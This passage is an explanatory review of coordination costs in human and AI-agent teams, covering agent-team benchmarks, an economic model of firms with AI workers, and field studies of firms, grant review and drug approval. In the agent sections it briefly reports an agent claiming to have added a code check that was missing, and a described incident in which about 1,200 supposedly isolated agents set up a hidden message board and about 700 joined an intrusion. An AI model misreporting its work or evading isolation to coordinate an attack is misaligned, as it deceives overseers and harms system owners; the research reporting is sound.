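Experiments on AI agents can help separate the effects of human psychology from those of coordination. An agent is a program built on a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. It has no career to protect and does not get bored. If teams of agents lose output as human teams do, human motives cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because language models learn from human writing and may pick up some human habits.

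Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- Centralised agents report to a coordinating agent.
- Decentralised agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree.
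- Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also let agents talk directly.

Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. For each task, the table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Working from a command line | +2% | −19% |
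| Fixing software faults | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third studies the company's operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The planning task has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see. The team used much of its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

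Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks as almost equally complex, so the opposite results probably come from how well each task can be divided. That fits Trammell's argument that some steps cannot start until others finish. It also means that a team may help a research project in one month and hinder it in the next, because searching the literature is easy to divide but working out why an experiment failed often is not.

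When a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks by itself, adding agents usually made results worse. This finding held up best under different statistical tests. It suggests that better models reduce the need for teams on any given task, although they may also make larger tasks possible, where a team would help again.

Some of the study's other figures should be read with caution. A single agent took an average of about seven turns of reasoning per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fit a curve to these averages in which turns grow faster than the number of agents, and it predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. But the averages come from teams organised in different ways, so the curve can't separate the effect of size from that of organisation. The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold. That figure estimates the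 extra computing caused by mistakes. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% for a single agent to 63% for independent teams.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair but limit what it can show about speed. A company with plenty of computing power might accept a wasteful team that finished sooner. Kim and colleagues suggest letting agents try several routes at once and dropping the worst ones, but they did not test this.

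The same researchers varied team size on its own in a smaller experiment with one to nine agents. Teams built on a weaker Google model did best with seven agents. Decentralised teams built on a stronger model did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for something like Brooks's law in teams of agents that build web applications. It finds that each agent processes the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. A rise in text per agent does not show that a ninth agent delays the work.

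### Why agents fail to work together

For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 652 programming tasks to study teamwork between AI agents. Each task involved adding two new features to the same piece of software. The features were compatible, but programmers adding them would often need to change the same or closely related code. Two agents took one feature each and worked on separate copies of the software, unable to see each other's changes. They could message each other at any time. A program then merged their work and tested both features.

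Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent building both features. Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks, and the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Part of that fall may arise because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, which would lower the success rate even without any coordination problem. If two features both work 68.6% of the time and their chances of working are independent, each works about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual success rates are lower, so coordination problems probably explain some of the fall but not all of it.

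Communication reduced conflicts between agents' edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating, which made them less likely to change the same lines of code. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of cases, compared with 52% otherwise. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits did not conflict, but the program failed when it ran.

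Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly described its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, such as when one asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

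*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) of seven systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the system, including vague roles and no clear rule for when to stop. People can therefore cause friction in a team of agents without being members of it. Another 37% of the failures came from misunderstandings between agents, and the rest from poor checking of the final work.

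Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed attempts by groups of AI agents at tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. Agents agreed too early, ignored dissent and dropped correct answers that only a minority supported. Many of the errors appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. These failures look much like those of the student groups that overlooked facts known to only one member. Because the study covered only failed attempts, it can't show how often agents make these mistakes.

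### Human psychology or coordination itself

These results suggest that human psychology does not cause all process loss. The agents in CooperBench had no salaries or reputations at stake, yet they duplicated work and broke promises. Much of the trouble seems to arise because each member of a team, whether a person or an agent, sees only part of the work. A single agent building both features could see all the code at once and had no teammate to misunderstand.

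The loss could be smaller. Khatua and colleagues occasionally saw agents divide the work well, by naming exact line numbers or offering each other a clear choice between two plans. Training might make that behaviour common. An organisation could also let agents see each other's code while they work, as programmers in most companies can. Neither change would help much with a task whose steps must be done in sequence.

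*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that failures in groups of AI agents often resemble those in human teams but can be more common, because language models and people think differently. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams usually gain from extra members, but they did not give their tasks to people, so it is unclear whether agents currently coordinate better or worse than programmers would under the same restrictions.

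Some of the losses seen with people would probably disappear with AI agents. Van Huyck's players chose low numbers to protect their own pay, and agents working only for a common goal would have no reason to do that. An agent that had not made the original decision might also abandon a failing project more easily than Staw's students did. Replacing people with agents could therefore remove some friction caused by motives but leave, or at first increase, the friction caused by divided information.

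### A model of firms with human and AI workers

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model around this distinction. The three work at Google DeepMind. They separate competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, a firm with m workers produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

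per worker, where L is the firm's competence and c is its workers' average ability to coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large for small firms and then levels off. If c is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because each worker has to divide their attention among more colleagues.

Output per worker is highest when firm size, m, equals 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. Imas and colleagues give most people in the example a c of 0.75, and workers with that value do best in firms of six. The best size rises to 34 when c is 0.95 and to 174 when c is 0.99. If c is above 1, larger firms always produce more per worker.

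Competence does not affect the best size, because doubling every worker's competence doubles output in firms of every size. Imperfect coordination therefore lowers output in this model without capping it. When a firm grows past its best size, output per worker falls but total output keeps rising. With a c of 0.75, doubling the size of a firm that is already very large raises its total output by about 68%. In the simple version of Brooks's formula, by contrast, adding people to a large enough team reduces its total output.

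Imas and colleagues also show why a team can beat a more capable individual. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. In their model, a firm's weaker skill sharply lowers its competence, so a firm with only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of both reaches 5. Copies of one AI model don't gain from being combined like this because they have the same strengths and weaknesses. Mixing different AI models might help, although Kim and colleagues found little sign of it. In their tests, mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams without a coordinator did two points better.

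The most important question is whether AI agents could reach a c above 1. Imas and colleagues, like Trammell, think copies of a model may have an advantage over people here, because they start with the same knowledge and can share their work. But the agents paired in CooperBench were also copies of the same model, and they still misjudged what their partners were doing, which an agent can't know from shared starting knowledge alone.

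Imas and colleagues accept that today's agents coordinate poorly. They cite an estimate by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by leading models, with the rest due to single agents working for longer. They also describe the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents then took part in an intrusion. The attack is evidence that large numbers of agents can act together, but these agents were acting on false beliefs about how their work would be scored.

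The model cannot predict when c might pass 1. Imas and colleagues chose the numbers in their example for illustration and stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The model gives the output of a firm of a certain size but not how long anyone waits for an answer, so it cannot show whether a fixed delay would limit a faster research process. It does show that firms could employ much more competent AI and still stay small if the AI coordinated no better than people do.

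### What short tasks leave out

Laboratory experiments on groups leave out most of the decision delay that slows real organisations, along with most of the politics. A session may last only 15 minutes, which is too short to include a two-week wait for a decision. The members of the group are also usually all present, have nothing else to do and can decide without anyone's permission.

Strangers may do worse than colleagues in other ways. People who have worked together for years know who understands which instrument and whose estimates are too optimistic. They have also had time to replace methods that don't work. Diehl and Stroebe made their groups take turns speaking because they wanted to measure the effect, whereas a company can collect ideas in writing. It is less certain that companies notice such losses, since a group that produces 56 ideas rarely finds out that its members could have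 produced 106.

Most of the tasks also had an answer or a score that the experimenters knew. In research, a team may not learn for years whether it chose the right experiment, and its members may disagree about what a good result would look like. That makes it harder to correct a mistaken majority or to tell whether a new way of working has helped. These problems are smaller for agents fixing software, because they can run a test and find out within minutes that their code doesn't work.

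None of the experiments on people sped up the work itself and then measured whether the time spent on discussion changed. An experimenter could do this fairly cheaply by giving some groups software that runs each simulated experiment in an hour and others software that runs it in a minute, and letting all the groups meet as often as they like. Comparing how long the groups spent on decisions would show whether the delay limits how fast they can go or only slows them down. Trammell's proposed test with AI agents would answer a different question, because it varies how many agents work on a problem, not how fast each one works.

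## Field experiments in firms, agencies and laboratories

In the most reliable field experiments, researchers choose at random which organisations, or which parts of one, will change a practice. These trials can last for months, long enough to include the politics and waiting that laboratory sessions leave out. Few have taken place in research organisations, and much of the best evidence on why organisations put up with frictions they could remove comes from factories and government offices.

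### Why firms pass up profitable improvements

Sialkot, Pakistan, has a cluster of firms that make footballs. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe how they invented a cutting die that wasted less artificial leather, the main raw material, and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to save money by using the die, but only five were using it fifteen months later.

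The economists suspected that the workers were the reason. Most of the firms paid their cutters and printers by the piece, so these workers gained nothing from saving leather, and the new die slowed them down, at least at first. If a cutter who normally finishes 100 sheets a day manages only 90 with the new die, he loses a tenth of his pay while the owner keeps the savings. Workers resisted in several ways, including misleading owners about the die's usefulness. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that the ability of managers and workers, firm size and football quality did not explain which firms adopted the die.

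Atkin and his colleagues tested their explanation with a second trial among the firms that already had the die. At some of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a one-time payment of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die competently. Of the 13 firms that received this offer and had not yet adopted the die, five then adopted it. None of the 13 similar firms without the offer did. If the offer had made no difference, the probability that all five adopters would be in the group that received it would have been about 2%.

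The payment may have worked in two ways. It made up for some of the wages a worker would lose while learning, and it led to a demonstration in front of an owner who might have heard that the die was useless. The trial can't separate these effects, but both help explain why owners had not offered such a small payment themselves. An owner who believes his cutters when they say the die is useless has no reason to pay them to use it.

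In Indian textile firms, the owners' lack of knowledge was a bigger problem. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested free management consulting in a trial with 17 firms. The consultants diagnosed problems in every plant but helped only a randomly chosen group of plants to carry out the recommendations. Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the help had opened more plants.

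Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials on innovation and business growth, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants estimated that their work would normally have cost about $250,000, so a firm paying the full price would have recovered it in a little over nine months. The size of the productivity gain is less certain than its direction, because Bloom and colleagues had put it at 11% in a 2011 draft.

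Bloom and his colleagues conclude that lack of information was the main barrier, because owners had often never heard of the practices the consultants recommended or did not see how they could help. However, plants that received only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly defined roles. Staff may need months of practice before they can run a useful daily meeting, even if the owner quickly learns that it would help. Competition had not driven out the worse firms, apparently because limits on managers' time kept the better ones from growing.

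According to the 2011 draft, better records also led owners to delegate more decisions to their middle managers, once the owners could see more easily what was happening in the plant. This suggests that a lack of information can cause delay indirectly, by making owners keep decisions that their managers could make sooner.

### Purchases that wait for approval

Government purchasing offers a more direct test of decision delay. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy goods for public offices, and monitors check and approve their purchases. The economists moved some authority from the monitors to randomly chosen officers, and offered some officers extra pay for good performance.

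Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. It helped more under monitors who tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect on average and helped only where monitors were prompt.

Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether a friction can cancel an improvement made elsewhere. Performance pay gave officers a reason to do their own part of the job better, but their extra effort seems to have achieved very little where the next step was slow, just as faster laboratory work helps less when managers take a month to approve the next experiment. The evidence isn't conclusive. The economists did not choose at random which officers had slow monitors, so those districts may have differed in other ways. They also measured prices, which are weak evidence of how many weeks anyone saved.

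Approvals that come only at the end of the fiscal year can limit how fast officers make purchases. If each purchase depended on the one before, an officer could complete only one a year, however quickly she prepared them. Letting officers buy without approval removes this limit, but paying them a bonus does not.

The lower prices in this trial suggest that greater autonomy did not encourage the waste or corruption that monitors are there to prevent. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, argues that in many places checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good, and recommends giving officers more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. It also warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, an effect the trial was too short to show. Later audits work fairly well for office supplies, because an auditor can compare the price with what other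 offices paid, but they are a poor substitute for prior approval when a mistake could injure a patient.

### Finding partners and judging new ideas

Scientists often choose their own collaborators, so a promising partnership may never start if neither person knows what the other is working on. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) examined this problem at Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals and institutes, which together employ more than 11,000 faculty. In early 2012, anyone who wanted to lead an application for a $50,000 grant in medical imaging had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly divided the 402 participants among rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes viewing and discussing posters of one another's ideas.

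Afterwards everyone received a booklet with every participant's poster and contact details. People from different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people who had shared a room, and lacked only the chance to talk during the session.

Two people who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two who had attended on the same evening in different rooms. The chance rose from 0.16% to 0.28%, and was small in both cases because each participant could work with only a few of the others. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would probably have done so without sharing a room. The difference is only eight pairs, so luck may explain much of it. Boudreau and his colleagues report a range of 4% to 112% for the increase, which is significant only at the 10% level in their main analysis.

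The sessions took about 600 hours of participants' time, or 75 hours for each of the eight extra pairs. That would be worthwhile if the meetings led to better research, but reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as the others. The study did not follow later publications.

The meetings also seem to have helped mainly people who already worked in the same clinical area. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs shared a clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. For people in different clinical areas, sharing a room made no clear difference. Having published together before was associated with an increase about a hundred times as large as the effect of sharing a room, which suggests that 90 minutes of conversation is a weak substitute for having worked together.

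Once scientists have found partners, they still have to persuade reviewers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition that the researchers set up at a leading research university. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. The pattern didn't fit the idea that evaluators were protecting their own interests or making more random mistakes in unfamiliar fields.

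The evidence is stronger for the effect of reviewers' expertise than for the effect of a proposal's novelty. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the study can show that a proposal tends to score lower when an expert in its own field reads it. But novelty can't be assigned at random. Reviewers may mark highly novel proposals down partly because many of them are unlikely to work, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the reviewers were right.

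If reviewers do undervalue novelty, adding more of them won't help much. Suppose every reviewer scores novel proposals one point too low on a ten-point scale and also makes some random error. Averaging ten reviewers instead of one removes most of the random error, but the score is still one point too low. A funder could do more by setting aside part of its budget for unusual proposals, which needs no extra reviewing time. Undervaluing novelty slows research by sending money to the wrong projects, so it could affect even an agency that makes decisions very quickly.

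### One person with AI or a pair

Organisations often create teams because no one person knows enough to do the work. At Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company with about 7,000 R&D staff, new products usually begin with a small group of technical and commercial employees. Senior executives said that difficulty scheduling meetings and cultural differences between the two sides could lower the quality of this work.

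In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026, first released in 2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues tested whether AI could replace the second person in a pair. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, they randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. Participants thought of five ideas for a real problem in their own business unit, chose one and developed it. Expert judges scored the solutions without knowing how participants had produced them.

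| | Average quality compared with one person without AI | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | Baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +6.3% | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +9.6% | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +10.2% | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as a pair without it, and adding a partner to someone with AI barely changed average quality. AI also seems to have supplied the kind of knowledge a partner was meant to provide. When working alone without AI, R&D specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists more commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

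Pairs with AI produced the most solutions in the top 10%, which is the study's best evidence for keeping teams. But a pair takes up two people's working day. Two people working separately with AI would each have a 7.7% chance of a top solution, so the chance that at least one succeeded would be 14.8%, almost the same as the pair's 15.0%. On this measure the pair has no real advantage, provided the company can tell which of the two separate solutions is better. Diehl and Stroebe made this kind of comparison for brainstorming groups.

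Picking the best idea may be difficult for people using AI. They picked the best of their five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI and 20% for random choice. The AI users still ended up with better solutions because their initial ideas were better. Their solutions were also more alike, so a company that replaced many of its teams with individuals using the same model might get fewer distinct ideas.

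Early results from the experiment also suggested that AI reduced the time spent on the task by about 16% for individuals and 13% for pairs. These figures exclude the time needed to arrange a meeting, because the organisers put partners in contact only when both had turned up. If an employee would otherwise wait a week for a colleague to be free, AI could save her much more time than it did in the workshop.

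The case for working alone is weaker later in a project, when a factory manager may have to change a production line and a lawyer may have to accept a legal risk. Both have a say in whether the project continues. AI may be able to provide their knowledge, but the project still needs their agreement. The experiment stopped before that stage. Most participants were also strangers to their partners, and Procter & Gamble helped fund the institute behind the study and employs four of its authors. But AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, and most participants had little experience with them, so one person may now be able to do more than these results suggest.

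### Cheap remedies and what carries over to research

Several of these frictions took little money to reduce once identified. The football firms needed about a month's pay for two workers, and the government of Punjab needed to change who could approve purchases. Consulting for the textile plants was expensive, but even at full price it would have paid for itself within a year.

Finding the problem was often harder than fixing it. Football makers could not correct an incentive problem that their workers were hiding, and textile owners could not ask for practices they had never heard of. Without a comparison of slow and prompt monitors, the government of Punjab might have concluded that performance pay doesn't work. Outside researchers found these problems with the help of trials that most organisations will never run. This helps explain why a friction can last for years even when removing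 it would cost little.

The gains were useful but modest compared with the accelerations that some people expect from AI. If each successive improvement raised productivity by 17%, as in the textile plants, an organisation would need five to double its productivity and 15 to raise it tenfold. Real improvements would probably overlap, so it might need more.

The purchasing results should carry over to research most easily, since public universities and government laboratories must also get approval to buy equipment and chemicals. A biologist waiting for a chemical may lose far more from the delay than from paying 9% too much. The textile results are most relevant to laboratories that do a lot of routine work, such as sequencing thousands of DNA samples, where managers can count defects and track stock much as factory managers do.

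The football results may apply to new research methods. A common data format might save an institute a lot of work but slow down the people who have to enter the data, who may get no credit for using it. Amit Khandelwal, one of the economists who ran the football trials, told Columbia Business School that workers commonly do not share all of the owners' interests. He suggested that firms may need to share the benefits of a new technology with workers to get honest advice about it.

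This remedy, paying people for good advice, is harder to apply to the choice of research projects because nobody will know for years whether the advice was good. A cutter can show an owner within minutes that a die saves leather, but a scientist can't quickly show that a different experiment would have led to a better drug.

These trials probably also make friction look easier to remove than it usually is, because economists can test only the changes that an organisation's leaders allow. A director may welcome a trial of a new purchasing rule, but she is much less likely to let researchers choose at random which departments lose their budgets or which managers lose their power to veto projects.

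## Records of project duration, team size and regulatory review

Records of ordinary work cover thousands of software changes, millions of scientific papers and decades of government decisions, far more than any field experiment could. But nobody assigned team sizes or approval times at random, so a project with a large team or a slow approval may have taken longer because it was difficult from the start.

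### Software changes split between sites

In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) studied two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent, each with staff in several countries. Every change to the software began as a formal request, and the company's system logged who edited the code and when. In one department, changes involving people at a single site took about 5 days on average from the first edit to the last, while those involving two or more sites took 12.7 days. In the other department, the averages were 7 and 18 days.

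A survey in the first department is consistent with this. About twice a month, developers had to wait for information, a discussion or a decision from colleagues at their own site, and they waited about as often for colleagues at other sites. The average wait was 0.9 days for a local colleague and 2.4 days for a distant one.

Judging by the logs, changes split between sites seem to have been slow mainly because more people worked on them, much as Brooks's law would predict, rather than because distance slowed each conversation. Herbsleb and Mockus compared changes that involved the same number of people, were about the same size and touched as many parts of the program. Among these, the ones split between sites did not take significantly longer. The same pattern appeared in both departments, across some 7,200 changes.

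Herbsleb and Mockus offer several guesses about why work across distant sites involves more people. A developer who can't tell who the right expert is at another site may recruit two or three people who each know part of the answer. She may also break code that somebody abroad maintains, which a third person then has to repair. A distant expert may have to find time to make a change for her, when a local one could have given advice in the corridor and left her to make it herself. In an average week, developers dealt with 16 people at their own site and only about five elsewhere, so they had far fewer chances to learn what people at other sites knew.

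Differences in difficulty could produce a similar pattern. A hard fault may need several experts who work in different countries, and it might take weeks to fix even if they shared an office. The logs record how many edits a change needed but not how hard it was to work out what to edit. Difficulty, rather than distance or coordination, may therefore explain some of the difference between 5 days and 12.7.

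Even if coordination caused all of the delay, it affected only part of the work. About 16% of the first department's changes crossed sites, so its average change took 6.2 days, and working at a single site would have cut that by about a fifth. In the second department, between 24% and 45% of changes crossed sites, and working at a single site would have cut the average time by between 27% and 41%. Neither department steadily reduced its share of cross-site changes over the two and a half to three and a half years of records, although both were under heavy pressure to deliver quickly.

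### What small and large teams produce

If extra people slow down a software change, large research teams might also achieve less than their size suggests. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 to see whether large and small teams produce different kinds of work.

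Their measure of disruption depends on how later authors cite a paper. If they cite it without citing the work it built on, the paper seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it seems to have developed an existing line of research. The score, which Wu and colleagues took from earlier research, is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b is the number that cite both it and some of its references, and c is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

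Larger teams scored lower on this measure. Between teams of one and teams of 50, papers dropped by 70 percentiles, software by 50 and patents by 30. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people as they moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't simply reflect which scientists join large ones. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, suggested to The Conversation that people in small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely unconnected projects.

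A low score does not mean that a team worked slowly or achieved little. In 1995 physicists reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier. The work won a Nobel prize, but the paper scores about −0.6 because people who cite it usually cite the earlier research too. Some problems of this kind need a large team from the start, so the problem determines both the team's size and the paper's score.

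Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2024) later questioned the measure itself, pointing out that a paper with more references tends to score lower whatever it contains. For example, if each later paper that cites it has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of its references, about a third of those later papers will cite at least one when the list has 20 references, and nearly two-thirds will when it has 50. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the years, so their effects are easy to confuse. When Petersen and his colleagues reanalysed the data to account for this, the effect of team size was very small, and it changed direction among teams of eight or more.

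Missing data can also distort the score. A paper whose references are absent from the database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as another paper cites it, because b and c are both zero. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such papers accounted for much of an apparent decline in disruption since the 1940s. The claim about that decline is separate from the claim about teams, but both used the same kind of score. The evidence that large teams make science less original is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2019, and it did not measure how long the research took.

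### Why teams keep growing

Research teams have been growing for decades despite the difficulty of coordinating them. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, attributes this growth to the accumulation of knowledge, which requires each generation of researchers to learn more before they can add anything new. They can study for longer or master a narrower field, and those who specialise need partners with other expertise.

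Jones found in American patent records that inventors were getting older before their first patent and switching fields less often, while the average team grew by about 17% a decade. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge. Cheaper travel, email and changing customs about whom to name as an inventor could also have made teams grow, but they don't explain as easily why inventors became more specialised and were older at their first patent.

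If Jones is right, coordination can take more effort without any organisation becoming worse run. When a team of ten grows by 17%, the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 to about 63. A manager who cut the team back to ten would avoid some meetings but lose knowledge the project needs. It might be better to give each person more of that knowledge. In the Procter & Gamble workshops described earlier, AI gave specialists some of what a partner from the other side of the business would have known.

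### Drug companies that keep going

A research organisation can also lose time by continuing projects it should stop. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test safety. Phase II trials involve up to a few hundred patients and test whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III trials may involve thousands. The table compares established companies with young ones that had no drug on the market and often only one in trials.

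| | Established companies | Young companies with little cash | Young companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Went on to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, went on to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The young companies took a larger share of their drugs into Phase II, but those drugs did worse there. On average, tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in the young companies' trials and 12% in the established companies' trials. Guedj and Scharfstein think the young companies' managers had too much to lose by stopping. A manager at a large company who drops one drug can move on to another, while the head of a company with a single drug may have to close the company. With more than $30 million in cash, such managers could continue without persuading new investors that the drug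 was promising.

They also tested the explanation that young companies take bigger risks for bigger rewards. The young companies' drugs were not noticeably more novel, and controlling for novelty and market size did not change the result. The few that reached the market earned about $13 million on average in their first year, compared with $100 million for established companies' drugs.

But reluctance to stop can't fully explain the table. Of the young companies' 96 original drugs, 8 (8%) reached Phase III, compared with 16% for the established companies. If the young companies had started with equally good drugs and only persisted with more of the weak ones, their share should have been at least as large. They may have started with weaker drugs or had less experience of running trials. Some may also have lacked the money for Phase III, which cost $86 million on average. *A Breath of Fresh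 Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, notes that companies choose which compounds to test partly on commercial grounds, so the drugs that different kinds of company bring into trials are not directly comparable.

*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) provides stronger evidence of attachment, from more than 10,000 trial projects at American companies. The average trial phase finished nearly a year later than planned, and companies were less likely to abandon late projects. They stopped 31% of projects after a given phase, and a fairly typical increase in delay (one standard deviation) reduced that by about four percentage points.

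To check whether late drugs were simply promising ones that deserved more careful testing, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays that arose because the hospitals running a trial had become busier with other trials. These delays were unrelated to the drug itself but had a similar effect. Having no other projects did not explain the result either, so this problem differs from the one Guedj and Scharfstein describe. The effect was about twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase, which fits Staw's finding that students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

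The late projects that companies kept going displaced new ones, particularly for other diseases, so one delay can lead to further losses. This friction might shrink if research became faster, because managers have less reason to feel committed to a drug when its trial finishes on time. But this is a guess. Guenzel and Liu measured unexpected delay, and managers might be just as attached to a trial planned to take four years.

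### Fields with a dominant scientist

Attachment to old ideas can also slow a whole field, even when nobody in it has formal authority over the others. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after eminent life scientists died early. Their former collaborators published less in the affected fields, while other scientists published more. In an earlier draft, which covers 452 of these deaths, the average increase among non-collaborators was 8.6%. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

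Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. This can happen even if the leader has blocked no one. A young biologist who expects hostile reviews may choose another subject, and no journal or funding agency will have a record of the paper she didn't write. Measurements of approval times would miss this friction.

The deaths may also have helped newcomers by freeing grant money or by leaving questions that the collaborators no longer pursued. The increase is modest, since a field that received 100 papers a year from outsiders would receive about 109. Some of those outsiders would presumably have published in other fields if the leader had lived, so the gain to science as a whole is smaller than the gain to the field.

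This friction could matter more if research accelerated, because careers would not shorten to match. If research ran ten times faster, a scientist who dominated a field for 20 years would do so through 200 years' worth of work at today's pace. But outsiders working that quickly might find it easier to start a rival field than to wait.

### Drug approval after 1992

Waiting times are better recorded for government decisions, because agencies usually log when an application arrives and when they decide on it. By the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve any new medicine sold in the United States, was taking more than two years to review many of them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying the FDA to review their drugs. The agency used the money to hire several hundred more staff, and in return it accepted target dates for its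 decisions. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

Much of the earlier delay in drug approval seems to have come from applications waiting for reviewers. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that approval times fell as the FDA gained staff, and that it mattered little whether companies or taxpayers provided the funding. The law that introduced company fees probably wasn't the only reason approvals became faster. The FDA had already begun to speed up some reviews under pressure from people with AIDS, and companies may have learned to submit better applications.

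The faster reviews saved 13 months, which is between 7% and 11% of the 10 to 15 years that Guenzel and Liu give for the whole process of developing a drug. Removing the review altogether would have saved only about another 13 months.

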